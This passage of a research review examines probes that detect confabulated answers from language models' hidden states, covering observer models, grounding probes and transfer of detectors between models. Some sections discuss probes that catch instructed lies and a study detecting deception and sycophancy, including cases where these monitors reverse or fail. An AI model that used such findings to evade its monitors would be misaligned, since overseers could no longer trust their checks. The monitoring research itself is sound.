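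Obeso and colleagues suggest that large generators' answers include facts that a small detector has never learned, so the detector can't distinguish them from fabrications. Small generators may also make cruder errors. The researchers point out that larger models also received more adapter parameters, which makes the advantage of large detectors less certain.

A larger model is a better detector, but it also writes answers that are harder to check. These effects work against each other when a model checks itself, which may be why Mistral did no better on its own answers than Qwen did on Qwen's, despite having more than three times as many parameters.

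A detector can also be trained on labelled answers from another model. A detector built on Mistral scored within 0.02 of its usual AUROC when trained on answers from Llama 3.1 8B instead of Mistral's. Reusing labelled answers this way saves money because labelling is the most expensive part of building a detector.

Even with an AUROC of about 0.9, the best detectors found only about 70% of the unsupported details in long answers while flagging 10% of the supported ones. In a separate test on short factual questions, the researchers made Llama 3.3 70B stop and decline whenever the detector's score passed 0.5. For every 100 questions, this reduced wrong answers from about 55 to about 10, but it also reduced correct answers from about 21 to about 10. Llama was checking its own answers in this test, but using a different model with the same AUROC to check them would involve much the same trade-off.

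### Trivia and the size of the detector

Mrykhin and Malykh (2026), in *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, used a lighter way of adapting the observer. They insert a few trained vectors into the model's input, next to the vectors for the real tokens, and train them together with a linear probe. The model's weights stay fixed, but the extra vectors change how it processes the answer. AUROCs for Qwen3 models checking their own TriviaQA answers were:

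| Model | Linear probe | With trained input vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.766 | 0.793 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.762 | 0.856 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.755 | 0.868 |

Mrykhin and Malykh then tested each detector on answers from the other models, first among these three and then among Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Gemma 3 12B. The detector on Qwen3-32B, the largest model, was the best for most generators. Small detectors did worse on stronger generators' answers but remained usable. They conclude that the size of the detector matters more than whether it runs on the model that wrote the answer.

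Each detector also generally did best on its own model's answers. This could mean that a model's states hold information about its own errors that another model's states lack. But each detector was also trained on its own model's answers, so testing it on another model's answers changes the kind of answer as well as which model wrote it. For example, a detector that has learned which questions are hard for Qwen3-8B would predict Gemma's errors less well, even if it used no information found only in Qwen's states.

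A program marked an answer as correct if it contained the reference answer, so refusals count as errors. This makes the observer's task easier because any observer can recognise a refusal from the text.

Changing the generator lowered AUROC far less than changing the task did. When the researchers trained detectors on two of their three datasets (trivia, school mathematics and medical exam questions) and tested them on the third, AUROC was between 0.52 and 0.63. Gemma 3 12B was both generator and detector in that test, so the drop was not caused by a mismatch between models.

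### Checking an answer against a source

An observer needs less knowledge if the answer has to follow from a supplied text, because it can check the answer against that text. The labels then indicate whether the text supports a statement. An unsupported statement may still be true, so these detectors find ungrounded statements rather than confabulated answers as defined here.

In *A Single Direction of Truth*, O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues (2025) gave frozen Gemma 2 models, used as observers, a news article followed by a summary sentence. They fitted a linear probe to the observer's hidden state at the final full stop. They measured performance by F1, which combines the share of errors caught with the share of flagged sentences that are actually wrong. With Gemma 2 9B, the probe scored 0.99 and 0.97 on two news datasets, and the best of four simpler detectors scored 0.05 to 0.08 lower.

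These scores probably overstate how well the method would work on natural errors. An OpenAI model wrote the false sentences under instructions to include an invented detail, and the true ones under different instructions. The probe may have learned the difference between the two kinds of writing, a risk that O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge.

Their third dataset, ContraTales, avoids obvious novelty by using stories whose last sentence contradicts an earlier fact, such as a bald man going for a haircut. F1 fell to 0.75 with Gemma 2 9B and 0.84 with Gemma 2 27B. If half the endings are contradictions, flagging every ending would give an F1 of 0.67, so 0.75 is a modest result.

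The researchers also added the probe's direction to the hidden states of Gemma 2 2B while it wrote summaries. With the largest push towards hallucination, 86% of summaries contained unsupported content. The largest push the other way reduced this to 35% but raised the repetition rate to 84%. On unrelated web text, the passages with the lowest hallucination scores were also repetitive. The direction seems to encode, at least partly, whether text is new or repeated. Invented details are always new, so a novelty detector would do well on the news datasets without representing truth.

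In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) used RAGTruth's human-annotated responses from six generators to avoid using errors produced on request. A frozen observer model read the source, the question and the response. The researchers averaged its hidden states over the response at one middle layer, compressed them to 512 dimensions and fitted a logistic regression to 15,090 labelled responses.

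On 2,700 test responses, AUROC was 0.879 with Qwen2.5 3B as the observer, 0.884 with Qwen2.5 7B, 0.888 with Llama 3.1 8B and 0.894 with Qwen2.5 14B. Size mattered little here, probably because the source supplies the facts that a small observer would otherwise lack. The results for the 14B observer, by generator, were:

| Generator | Responses with unsupported content | Text classifier | Observer probe |
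|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.3% | 0.767 | 0.811 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 10.2% | 0.731 | 0.824 |
| Llama 2 70B | 38.0% | 0.873 | 0.865 |
| Llama 2 13B | 46.0% | 0.885 | 0.916 |
| Llama 2 7B | 50.2% | 0.820 | 0.842 |
| Mistral 7B | 55.8% | 0.882 | 0.886 |

The text classifier is LettuceDetect, a much smaller language model fine-tuned on the same annotations. Over all responses it scored 0.864, which is 0.030 less than the probe. Averaging the two detectors' outputs raised the score to 0.924.

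Rathmayr and colleagues used the same probe for all six generators. When they left one generator out of the training data, the average score barely changed, and they estimated that it would probably drop by no more than about 0.02 on a new generator. However, all six generators date from 2023, so the test doesn't measure how well the probe would do on the longer and more accurate answers of current models.

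Asking the observer whether the response contained anything unsupported worked much worse than the probe, with an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.73 for the Qwen models and 0.42 for Llama. The comparison favours the probe, which was trained on thousands of labelled examples, while the question had a single untuned wording. But the labels may not explain the whole gap. Obeso and colleagues got only 0.58 to 0.68 when they asked models about their own sentences in long answers, and fine-tuning the models to answer that question helped only slightly.

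### Two results on RAGTruth

These scores seem to contradict *PARALLAX*, in which nearly all detectors were close to chance on RAGTruth. The two detectors there most like the observer probes are Azaria and Mitchell's classifier and the study's own detector, DRIFT.

| | *PARALLAX* | Rathmayr and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Responses for fitting | About 400 | 15,090 |
| Tasks | News and question answering | Question answering, summaries and business descriptions |
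| Model whose states are read | Llama-3.3-70B | Four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters |
| Tokens | Average over the response (DRIFT), last token (Azaria and Mitchell) | Average over the response |
| Layers | Differences between four upper layers (DRIFT), one layer (Azaria and Mitchell) | One middle layer |
| Inputs to the classifier | 49,164 for DRIFT | 512 |
| AUROC | 0.47 and 0.46 | 0.88 to 0.89 |

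The use of an observer is unlikely to be the difference, since Llama-3.3-70B was probably reading other models' text too.

Some of the higher score comes from mixing groups with different error rates. Based on the rates in the earlier table, a detector given only the name of the model that wrote each response would have an AUROC of 0.72, and one given only the task would have about 0.73. The 14B probe averaged 0.857 within single generators and 0.859 within single tasks, so about 0.86 is a fairer figure than 0.89. This correction removes only about 0.03 of the 0.4 gap. The corrected figure may still be slightly high, because a probe can detect the task within one generator's responses and the generator within one task.

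The amount of training data probably explains more. In a smaller experiment, Rathmayr and colleagues fitted each probe to 4,000 responses instead of 15,090. The probes scored 0.73 to 0.80 when they averaged over the response at the chosen middle layer, and 0.63 to 0.70 when they read only the second-last token. Having too many inputs also lowered the scores. With all 15,090 responses but no compression, the probes fitted the training data almost perfectly, but their test scores fell to between 0.79 and 0.85. A stronger penalty on large weights fully restored the scores.

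DRIFT had about 100 times as many inputs as labelled responses, so a weak result is unsurprising. But *PARALLAX* chose the penalty by cross-validation, and Dubanowska and colleagues got 0.64 to 0.69 from linear probes within single RAGTruth tasks. That imbalance could explain a score of 0.6 more easily than one of 0.47. Sampling error can't explain the gap either, because even a test on 100 responses would have a margin of roughly 0.12 around an AUROC of 0.5.

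The two studies may also have given their models different text. Whether a response is grounded depends on its source, so a detector would perform close to chance if the input left out the source passages, or if Llama-3.3-70B wrote new responses while the labels belonged to the old ones. *PARALLAX* describes a model answering freely and experts labelling the result, which could involve this mismatch because RAGTruth's annotators never saw Llama-3.3-70B's responses. Neither explanation is established. Fitting a detector to the same 400 responses with Rathmayr and colleagues' method would show how much of the gap comes from the amount of data.

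So the result in *PARALLAX* is good evidence that its detectors failed with few labels, but not that RAGTruth lacks a detectable signal. LettuceDetect also reached 0.864 using only the text of the source and response, without the hidden states of any large model.

### What a model's own states could add

The source of a signal, whether the generator or an observer, doesn't matter for catching errors, but it does matter for the claim that a model's hidden states reveal when it is confabulating. If an observer detects errors as well as the generator's own states do, the signal is available from the text and the observer's knowledge. It is then no evidence that the generator's states contain a sign of confabulation that an observer has no access to.

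A "private" sign would be information in the generator's hidden states about what that particular model knows, which another model couldn't recover from the same text. For instance, the states might indicate that the generator's weights hold little about the Oscars of 1968. The states over a finished answer contain no extra record of how the model wrote it, because they depend only on the text, including the prompt, and on the model's weights. Running the same text through the same model again gives the same states, apart from rounding.

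The most direct test is to measure the own-state advantage:

advantage = AUROC from the generator's states − AUROC from the observer's states.

The generator's probe and the observer's probe have to be fitted to the same labelled answers with the same method, and they have to score the same answers. The two models also have to be about equally capable. If one is much larger, its probe could do better because that model has more factual knowledge.

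If no well-matched observer is available, two models can check each other. Suppose the AUROCs are:

| States read | Large model's answers | Small model's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Large model | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Small model | 0.84 | 0.88 |

On the large model's answers, detection using its own hidden states scores 0.05 higher than detection using the small model's states. The large model's states also score higher on the small model's answers, by 0.03. The average advantage of using a model's own states is therefore (0.05 − 0.03)/2 = 0.01. Averaging cancels out the generally better detection with the large model's states and the greater difficulty of its answers, provided that these two effects are additive.

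Even with an advantage of zero, the generator's states could contain a private sign of confabulation. Two models with the same overall accuracy get different questions right, so the observer will sometimes have the right answer when the generator confabulates. This raises the observer's score and could mask useful information in the generator's states. A second comparison addresses this problem by combining scores. Suppose one observer scores 0.85, adding a second observer raises this to 0.87, and adding the generator's own states instead raises it to 0.90. Of the 0.05 gained from the generator's states, 0.02 might have come from adding any second model, but the other 0.03 would be specific to the generator.

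The studies above come close to this test but do not run it. Two of them, by Obeso and colleagues and by Mrykhin and Malykh, compared detectors on the same answers, but trained each detector on its own model's answers and used models of different sizes. Rathmayr and colleagues did not fit a probe to any generator's own states, although four of their six generators have public weights. The differences of 0.02 to 0.04 in the five-model comparison suggest that the average advantage of using a generator's own states is small on long answers, unless differences in the observers' knowledge hide a larger one.

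## Whether different models share the same features

The observer probes of Obeso and colleagues and of Mrykhin and Malykh each read only one model's hidden states, so they avoid the differences between generators. A detector that reads the generator's own states needs labelled answers from each new model, unless the new model is similar enough to the old one for the detector to transfer.

A statement that a detector "works across models" can mean any of three things, listed here from weakest to strongest:

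| Claim | Meaning | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Refitting | One recipe gives a good probe on every model, with new labelled answers each time | The margin over the baselines on each model, with the recipe fixed beforehand |
| Shared feature | A measurement differs between confabulated and other answers in the same direction in every model, at a similar relative depth | The sign, size and best layer of the difference in each model |
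| Direct transfer | A trained detector works on a new model without new confabulation labels | The detector's score on a model that played no part in building it |

A layer's relative depth is its number divided by the model's total number of layers, so layer 14 of 28 and layer 16 of 32 are both at 50%.

Refitting a probe on each model can succeed even when the models share no feature. If confabulation raised spectral entropy in one model and lowered it in another, a probe fitted to each would learn the right sign from that model's labels, and the two could do equally well. But a probe fitted to one model and applied to the other would get most pairs wrong. Most of the evidence so far concerns refitting, including *PARALLAX*, which fitted new probes on each of its twelve models, and Kazei, who did the same on each of his three.

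The evidence is mixed on whether the best layer to probe sits at a similar relative depth in different models. Excluding GPT-2, the best layer in the models Cho and colleagues tested was 46% to 75% of the way up. Bar-Shalom, Frasca and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Token Probes*, fitted a separate probe at every layer for each of the first three and last three tokens of the answer. On questions about film roles, the signal was strongest around the middle layers in Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B, but in the final layers in Qwen2.5-7B. Mistral's best position, at the 14th layer and the first token, scored about 0.07 AUROC below the best positions in the other two models. The middle layers are therefore a reasonable place to start, but a new model may need its own search.

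### Why copying the weights fails

Two models can hold the same information in a different arrangement. In the earlier example with two-number states, the detector weights (−1, 1) separated the classes perfectly. If a second model stored the same two numbers in the opposite order, as it might, the copied detector would rank every pair the wrong way round, for an AUROC of 0. Reordering the numbers in a model's states, and the model's own weights to match, leaves its output unchanged, so training does not favor the same order in every model.

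With real models, a detector moved from one model to another is more likely to perform at chance. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√4096, or 1/64, so they are almost perpendicular. *CHORD* (2026) includes a small pilot test of this with Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Ministral 3 8B, whose hidden states have the same width. The researchers trained three kinds of detector on each model, including semantic entropy probes and Azaria and Mitchell's classifier, and ran them unchanged on the other two. All three kinds did well on the model they were trained on and fell close to random guessing on the others.

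### Mapping one model's states onto another's

One remedy is to translate the states first. Let B be the model that already has a probe, and A the new model. The procedure is:

1. Run both models on the same neutral text and store their states at matching points. The models may split the text into different tokens, so the end of each passage is a safe choice.
2. Find the matrix M and the constant vector b that minimise the sum of ‖M·h_A + b − h_B‖² over the passages, usually with a penalty on large entries in M (ridge regression).
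3. For a new answer from A, compute M·h_A + b and score the result with B's probe.

Suppose A stores B's two numbers in the opposite order and twice as large, so that the confabulated state (2, 3) in B corresponds to (6, 4) in A. The fitted map M swaps the numbers back and halves them, so B's probe gives the answer its original score of 1. Replacing B's probe weights w with Mᵀw = (0.5, −0.5) gives the same score directly from A's state, since 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 4 = 1. Fitting M requires no confabulation labels, but it requires plenty of text, because a map from Llama 3.1 8B to Qwen2.5-7B has 4,096 × 3,584 entries, or nearly 15 million.

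*Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) used linear maps of this kind to move features for probing from a Pythia model with 70 million parameters to one with 160 million. It also moved directions between Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B that change the language of a reply. It connected the 20th of 26 layers in the smaller Gemma model with the 33rd of 42 in the larger, which are at nearly the same relative depth. *PRISM* (2026) fitted a map from a small model to a larger one in the same family, using only harmless inputs, to transfer directions that alter how models call tools.

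Probes and steering directions need different rules for transfer between models. A probe measures a state, so its weights are multiplied by the transpose of the map from the new model to the old one, as in the example. A steering direction is a displacement of the state, so it is multiplied by a second map, fitted from the old model to the new one. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions Within and Across Language Models?* (2026) applies both rules and uses a map that only rotates or reflects the states as a control, because the two rules then give the same vector. Its maps are fitted on ordinary text that doesn't involve the concept, so a transferred direction can work only if both models encode the concept along directions that these maps already align.

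That condition is easier to meet for the language of a reply than for confabulation. Language affects nearly every token, so a map that got it wrong would fit badly. But the squared distance depends mostly on the directions in which the states vary most, so a map could reproduce 99.9% of the variation in B's states and still lose a signal that lies in the remaining 0.1%. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, found a signal like this in GPT-2, where the direction that predicts errors on single tokens lies among directions with little variation. *PRISM* compresses each model's states to their main components before fitting the map, which reduces the data needed but would make such a loss more likely.

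A probe translated from model B to model A can also appear to work when it has learned only to recognise obscure questions, because obscure topics are obscure for every model and both models' states encode the topic. One control is to train a text classifier on model B's labels and test it on model A's. The classifier needs no map, and a probe that detects what A knows should outperform it. A sharper test uses only questions that exactly one of the two models answers correctly. If the translated probe flags the questions that A gets wrong, it detects something about A, but if it flags those that B gets wrong, the map has transferred little more than information about the question.

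### One detector with an adapter for each model

Bar-Shalom and colleagues trained the translation and the detector together. Their detector, ACT-ViT, treats the hidden states of an answer as an image, with layers as rows and tokens as columns. It shrinks every image to the same size, eight rows by 100 columns in most tests. Each language model has its own linear adapter, which then converts each state to a common width. A vision transformer shared by all the models estimates whether the answer is correct.

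They tested it on Mistral-7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5-7B with five datasets each. Four datasets ask factual questions, one of them with supporting text supplied. The fifth asks whether a film review is positive, so a wrong answer there is a misjudgement and not an invented fact. To simulate a new model, they trained the shared network on the other two models, froze it, and trained only a new adapter on the left-out model's labelled answers. Averaging their published scores over the 15 combinations gives:

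| Detector | Labelled answers used | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Best linear probe | Target model, one dataset | 0.826 |
| ACT-ViT, trained from scratch | Target model, one dataset | 0.844 |
| ACT-ViT, frozen network and new adapter | Other two models, then target model, one dataset | 0.847 |
| ACT-ViT, trained on everything | All three models, all datasets | 0.855 |

A network trained without data from the target model thus worked as well on that model as one trained on it from the start. This is evidence that something useful carries over between models, but the transfer isn't direct, because the adapter needed labels from the target model. Reusing the network also improved the score by only 0.003 over training from scratch on the same labels.

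The adapter may account for much of the detector's accuracy, since it has thousands of weights for each number it produces and learns from correctness labels. Training the adapter in the same way on a frozen network with random weights would measure how much it contributes.

Reusing a trained network would mainly save labels. On Mistral's answers to one set of questions, ACT-ViT with 1,000 labelled answers beat the best linear probe with 10,000. But ACT-ViT had already trained on Mistral's answers to the other four datasets, so the saving applies to a new dataset on a known model. Repeating the test with all of Mistral's data withheld from that earlier training would show whether a new model also needs fewer labels.

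### Features that need no map

A measurement that doesn't depend on coordinates, such as spectral entropy, can be compared between models without mapping one model's coordinates onto another's. In 2026 Edrington, Lyra and Watson reported the largest study of such features, covering more than 5,600 trials on 16 models from six families, with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. They took the features from the key vectors that a model caches for attention, not from its hidden states. They report AUROCs of 0.93 to 0.995 within models for confabulation, deception, sycophancy and refusal, and describe spectral entropy as the most universal feature across architectures.

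The AUROCs support only the claim that a detector can work when refitted to each model. A within-model AUROC measures how well a detector separates answers from the model it was fitted to, and it would be just as high if the feature rose with confabulation in eight models and fell in the other eight. The statement about spectral entropy is closer to a claim about a shared feature, but supporting it requires the sign and size of the difference in each model. All the scores also depend on the linear correction for length that *Persona Intensity Produces a Dose-Response Shift in KV-Cache Spectral Shape* called into question.

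A feature may not give a transferable detector even if it differs between confabulated and correct answers in the same direction in every model. Suppose confabulated and correct answers have spectral entropies of about 5 and 4 bits in one model, and about 8 and 7 in another. Entropy separates the two kinds of answer perfectly within each model (AUROC 1), but a cut-off of 4.5 bits, chosen on the first model, flags every answer from the second as confabulated. Rescaling the entropies on a batch of unlabelled answers, as Alansari and colleagues did between languages, would correct this if both models confabulate about equally often.

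A detector can also work without hidden states. The GURI detector in *Gray-Box Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Token Identities* (2026) uses a model's outputs, including which tokens it produced, and represents each token by a random code that all models share. Without refitting, it beat the new model's own confidence in 17 of 18 transfers among Gemma, Llama and Ministral models. In five of the 18, it also beat an earlier output-based detector that had been trained on the new model's labels. When the dataset changed along with the model, GURI did not beat confidence on average in every case.

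GURI's scores provide a baseline for hidden-state detectors. If a detector that uses only outputs can transfer between models without new labels, successful transfer does not prove that the models share an internal feature. For its transfer to suggest a shared feature, a hidden-state detector would have to outperform the output-based one on the same transfers.

### Leaving one model out

The direct test of transfer is to leave each model out in turn. The researcher fits the detector on the remaining models, chooses its layer, sign and cut-off using only those models, and then runs it once on the model left out. The test questions should also be new, because if all the models answered the same questions, the detector could learn which ones tend to produce errors.

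Suppose a detector is trained on three of four models and tested on the fourth, with each model left out once, and the AUROCs are 0.85, 0.80, 0.78 and 0.22. The detector works on the first three models but is reversed on the last, where it gives the correct answer a higher confabulation score than the confabulated one in 78% of pairs. With only the average AUROC of 0.66, the detector would look weak but usable. Flipping its sign on the last model would raise that AUROC to 0.78 and the average to 0.80, but nobody could know to flip it without labelled answers from that model. Results therefore have to be reported for each model separately, with the sign fixed in advance.

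Agreement between a few models on the direction of an effect is weak evidence. If each model's direction were a coin toss, at least three of four models would agree 62.5% of the time, and at least 13 of 16 would agree about 2% of the time. But models from one family share much of their design and training, so they may agree for that reason alone. In the worst case, 16 models from six families count as only six coin tosses. All six families would then have to agree for the result to be unlikely by chance (3%), since at least five would agree 22% of the time. It is safer to leave out a whole family at once.

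Checking the sign on a new model takes few labels. If the AUROC is either 0.78 or 0.22, and nine confabulated answers are paired at random with nine correct ones, most of the pairs will give the correct sign about 97% of the time. The detector then no longer transfers without labels, but 18 is far fewer than the thousands that many probes need.

### Reversal in a test with deliberate lies

In *Rift*, Nyoma (2026) ran a cross-family test on lies told under instruction, using 24 facts and three small models (Qwen2.5-1.5B, Phi-3-mini and SmolLM2-1.7B). He asked plain questions to get honest answers, and told the model to stay in character in a story where the true answer is wrong to get lies.

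To compare the models, he described each state by its cosine similarity to the states of 48 neutral prompts, which were the same for every model:

rᵢ = h·aᵢ / (‖h‖ ‖aᵢ‖),

where aᵢ is the state for the i-th prompt. If two models' states differ only by a rotation and a change of scale, these 48 numbers are identical in both. He read them at 65% of each model's depth, rescaled them within each model, and trained a linear probe on one model at a time.

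Across the six transfers between families, AUROC ranged from 0.87 to 0.98 and averaged 0.933. But only the lies came with a story, so the probe could have been detecting the story instead of the lie. Probes trained on story prompts and tested on prompts that asked the model to bluff in a game, or the reverse, still averaged 0.821 between families. Both kinds of prompt ask for a falsehood, so this result shows that the probe recognises more than one wording of the request, which a text classifier could also do.

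The prompts for lies were also longer. When Nyoma padded the honest prompts to the same length with meaningless filler, transfers between Qwen and SmolLM2 stayed at 0.87 to 0.90. Transfers involving Phi-3 collapsed or reversed. The probe trained on Qwen fell from 0.96 to nearly 0 on Phi-3, so it still separated the classes almost perfectly, but with the labels swapped. A probe refitted on Phi-3 would probably have scored close to 1, which would have hidden the reversal.

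Nyoma found that the filler moved Phi-3's honest and lying states much further apart than it did in the other two models. He leaves open whether length or the filler itself caused the reversal. With three models and 24 facts, the experiment can't show how common such reversals are. It also can't settle anything about confabulation, because a confabulating model hasn't been told to be wrong. Edrington and colleagues report that confabulation and deception have different signatures.

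### A signal that some models lose

Differences between models might lie deeper than coordinates or signs, if some models don't hold the signal at all in a form that a probe can read. Carmichael examined this possibility for errors on single tokens. He had models read Wikipedia text and measured their loss at each token, which is minus the logarithm of the probability they gave to the token that actually came next. His measure works as follows:

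1. Fit a regression that predicts the loss from the highest probability the model gave to any token and from the length of the hidden state.
2. Label each token by whether its loss was above or below that prediction.
3. Train a linear probe to predict the label from the hidden state.
4. Rank the tokens by probe score and by loss, and compute the correlation between the ranks after removing what confidence and state length explain.

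The correction in the last step lowered the correlation from 0.514 to 0.289 on the smallest GPT-2, and by an average of 60% across 14 models. Most of what a simple probe finds for this target is therefore the model's confidence, which is available from the output.

The signal that remains after correcting for confidence differs between models. Among models with about 3 billion parameters, it was 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 and 0.091 in Llama 3.2, a 2.9-fold difference. Seven probes trained from different random starting points gave 0.225 to 0.288 on Qwen and 0.084 to 0.102 on Llama. These ranges don't overlap, but they measure only variation between probes, and a comparison of one Qwen model with one Llama model can't show what caused the difference. A stricter correction for confidence reduced the Llama figure to −0.005, leaving almost no signal.

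Carmichael looked for the cause in Pythia, a set of models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters trained on the same text in nearly the same way. The models with 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters, which both have 24 layers and 16 attention heads per layer, scored 0.105 and 0.106. The other six sizes scored between 0.208 and 0.382. A second 1.4-billion-parameter model, trained on the text with duplicates removed, scored 0.100. More flexible probes and other layers did not recover the signal.

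He calculates a p-value of 0.036, because grouping the two low models together gives the largest gap of the 28 possible ways to pick two from eight. But picking the two lowest scores always gives the largest gap, so the p-value means little unless he chose the grouping before seeing the results. An alternative is to calculate the chance that the two lowest-scoring models would have the same numbers of layers and heads. That chance is 7%, because two of the 28 pairs match in this way, this pair and the models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. The repeat run makes it unlikely that the 1.4-billion-parameter model scored low because of an accident of training, but it adds no new configuration. The results therefore suggest a link to 24 layers and 16 heads but don't establish it.

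Earlier training checkpoints show that the low-scoring design can hold the signal. Near the start of training, the 1-billion-parameter model scored 0.315 and the 1.4-billion-parameter model scored 0.297. Both dropped below 0.15 about a tenth of the way through. The smaller model recovered to 0.246. The larger one recovered briefly but ended at 0.106, even though by then it predicted text better than the smaller model.

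### Architecture, training or the choice of measure

Architecture can't be the whole explanation. Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B have the same hidden-state size and the same number of layers and heads, yet Carmichael measured 0.313 in Mistral and 0.093 in Llama. Despite his paper's title, he limits the causal claim to models trained with the same recipe and says that the recipe affects which architectures lose the signal. Llama 3.2 1B, at 0.286, differs from the 3B model in both architecture and training, so comparing them doesn't separate the two causes.

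Kazei suggests that Llama 3's hidden states contain more information about correctness than Qwen's because Meta trained Llama to refuse instead of making confident errors. This would have happened in post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into a chat model. His explanation is plausible, since a model can refuse selectively only if its states contain some information about what it is likely to get wrong. But the difference between the models is smaller than his margins suggest, because much of Llama's lead came from weaker text baselines.

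Kazei's result also appears to contradict Carmichael's. Kazei found the largest margins for correctness in Llama 3.2 3B, one of the models where Carmichael found almost no signal. Similarly, Carmichael measured 0.093 in Llama 3.1 8B, but Wang's probe reached 0.70 on that model's confident financial answers, compared with 0.54 for the combined confidence signals.

The results most likely differ because the studies measured different things. Carmichael's probe predicts whether a single token of existing text will have a higher surprisal than the model's confidence implies. Kazei's and Wang's probes predict whether the model's own answer will be wrong. An unusual synonym can have high surprisal without being a factual error, and a false name can be the token to which the model assigns the highest probability. When Carmichael applied his probes to fluent falsehoods in TruthfulQA, the AUROCs on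 three chat models were 0.50, 0.57 and 0.56. A low score on his measure is therefore weak evidence that a confabulation detector will fail on Llama.

The score also affects practical monitoring less than a threefold difference suggests. Carmichael had the probe and a confidence monitor each flag the 20% of tokens they ranked worst, and counted any token with a loss above the median as an error. The errors that only the probe caught made up 14.5% of all errors for Mistral 7B and 12.0% for Llama 3.1 8B. By his calculation, replacing the probe with a random ranking would give 13.0% on GPT-2.

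Post-training could still account for part of the disagreement over Llama 3.2 3B. Carmichael lists the model without the "Instruct" label that Meta gives its chat version, so he probably tested the base model, which lacks the refusal training Kazei has in mind. Among the Qwen 2.5 models he tested, the chat versions showed the same pattern as the others, but that is weak evidence about training aimed specifically at refusals. A base model and its chat version have the same architecture, so fitting correctness probes to both, on the same questions and with the same baselines, would isolate the effect of post-training.

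Post-training may also affect which parts of a detector can transfer. Qwen3-1.7B nearly always begins a refusal with "As", while Llama 3.2 3B sometimes opens with "I'm not aware of". Kazei's refusal probe on Qwen relies heavily on the signal for a coming "As". A map fitted on neutral text should match that signal well between the two models, because the word is common in all kinds of text. On Llama, the translated probe would therefore detect an opening that the model seldom uses to refuse. To transfer, the probe would have to detect a decision to decline that precedes the choice of words.
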